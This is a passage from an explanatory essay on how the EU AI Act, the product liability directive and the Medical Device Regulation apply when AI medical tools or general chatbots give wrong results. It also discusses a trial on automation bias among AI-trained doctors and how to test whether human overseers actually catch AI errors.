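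If this model went on sale in 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly, those rules don't apply. The clinic's main duty under the Act is then to support its staff's AI literacy, and it has probably failed to do so if it gave the receptionist no training. The delay matters less for the maker, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires it to reduce the risk of use error and to consider the knowledge and training of its intended users.

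The patient can sue the clinic for negligence under national law, and would probably win. She can also sue the maker under the new directive, but one missed tumor doesn't prove that the software was defective, because no such tool catches every tumor. She would have a better case if the software missed tumors much more often than the maker had advertised, or if a salesperson had told the clinic that anyone could supervise it. A breach of Article 14 could lead the court to presume a defect, but only if that article applied to the product.

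If the court finds a defect and values the patient's loss at €100,000, the maker owes her the whole amount, even if the clinic was 80% to blame because of its incompetence. The maker can then try to recover some of the money from the clinic. The court could reduce the award if the patient had ignored letters asking her to come back for another scan.

### A person with a chatbot at home

Suppose a real man at home has the brain bleed from the Oxford trial. He asks a general chatbot about his headache but doesn't mention that it began suddenly, and the chatbot tells him to lie down.

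Nobody had a duty under the AI Act to supervise this conversation competently. The European Commission explains that chatbot makers must ensure people know they are interacting with AI, a duty that took effect in August. The man already knew this, so the duty wouldn't have helped him. A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, because its maker doesn't offer it for diagnosis, so Article 9 doesn't require the maker to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, even though people will obviously ask about their health. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, but these concern large-scale risks rather than individual cases like this patient's headache.

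The Act therefore gives more protection to the clinic's patient, whose scan a professional is supposed to check, than to the man who uses the software alone. If a maker advertised its chatbot as a way to decide whether to go to the hospital, it would find it harder to stay outside the high-risk rules, because sales material helps determine a product's intended purpose.

The liability directive applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it covers software that a company supplies for free. A company can't exclude its liability by contract, so a "sole risk" clause like OpenAI's would not defeat the claim. But the man would have to show that the bad advice came from a defect, and that better advice would have got him to the hospital in time.

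The maker might also argue that the directive covers software but not information. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot is different because the software itself produces the advice, and software is now a product. That seems the better argument, but the courts will have to settle it.

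The man's own conduct could reduce his compensation. If the chatbot had told him to call an ambulance and he had ignored it, a court could fairly count that against him. His failure to mention the sudden start is much harder to call a fault, because he probably didn't know it mattered.

### Whether training makes people competent overseers

A duty to assign trained overseers protects patients only if training helps people notice a system's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, of 44 doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), lists the course topics as what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

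Each doctor worked through six fictional cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received advice with no errors. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower, and were 18.3 points less accurate in naming the most likely diagnosis. If the errors harmed only the three cases that contained them, an average loss of 14 points means a loss of about 28 points in those cases.

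AI-Rx concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias, and that the solution is better system design, not better education. Doctors in the trial still lost 14 points after taking the course, which is a serious problem. But all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show how much it helped. Without the course, they might have lost the same 14 points, or 30.

To measure the benefit of training, researchers would need to randomize the training as well as the errors. Some trained and some untrained doctors would get correct advice, and the rest would get flawed advice. The benefit is then

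(untrained doctors' loss from flawed advice) − (trained doctors' loss from flawed advice).

If untrained doctors lost 30 points and trained doctors lost 14, training would have prevented 16 points of harm, or about half.

The trial may also underestimate the bias in ordinary practice, because half the cases in the flawed group contained an error, which might have made some doctors more wary. But the patients were fictional, and doctors may take more care with real ones.

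There is little evidence yet that training people in AI makes them better at overseeing it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. It notes that research on automation bias at this stage of medical training remains limited.

The evidence that knowing the subject helps is somewhat better. In the experiment with hidden programming defects, programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A clinic should therefore start by choosing someone who can read a scan, because a 20-hour AI course wouldn't teach a receptionist to recognize a tumor. But bad advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan, who had both medical knowledge and AI training.

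Regulators will find it hard to tell whether a deployer's overseers are good enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can quickly check that an employee has a training certificate, but needs an experiment to find out whether the employee catches mistakes. A clinic, for example, could mix 30 old scans with known errors into the normal work and count how many the employee corrects. Even if the employee corrected all 30, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, but the result would still be much better evidence than the certificate.
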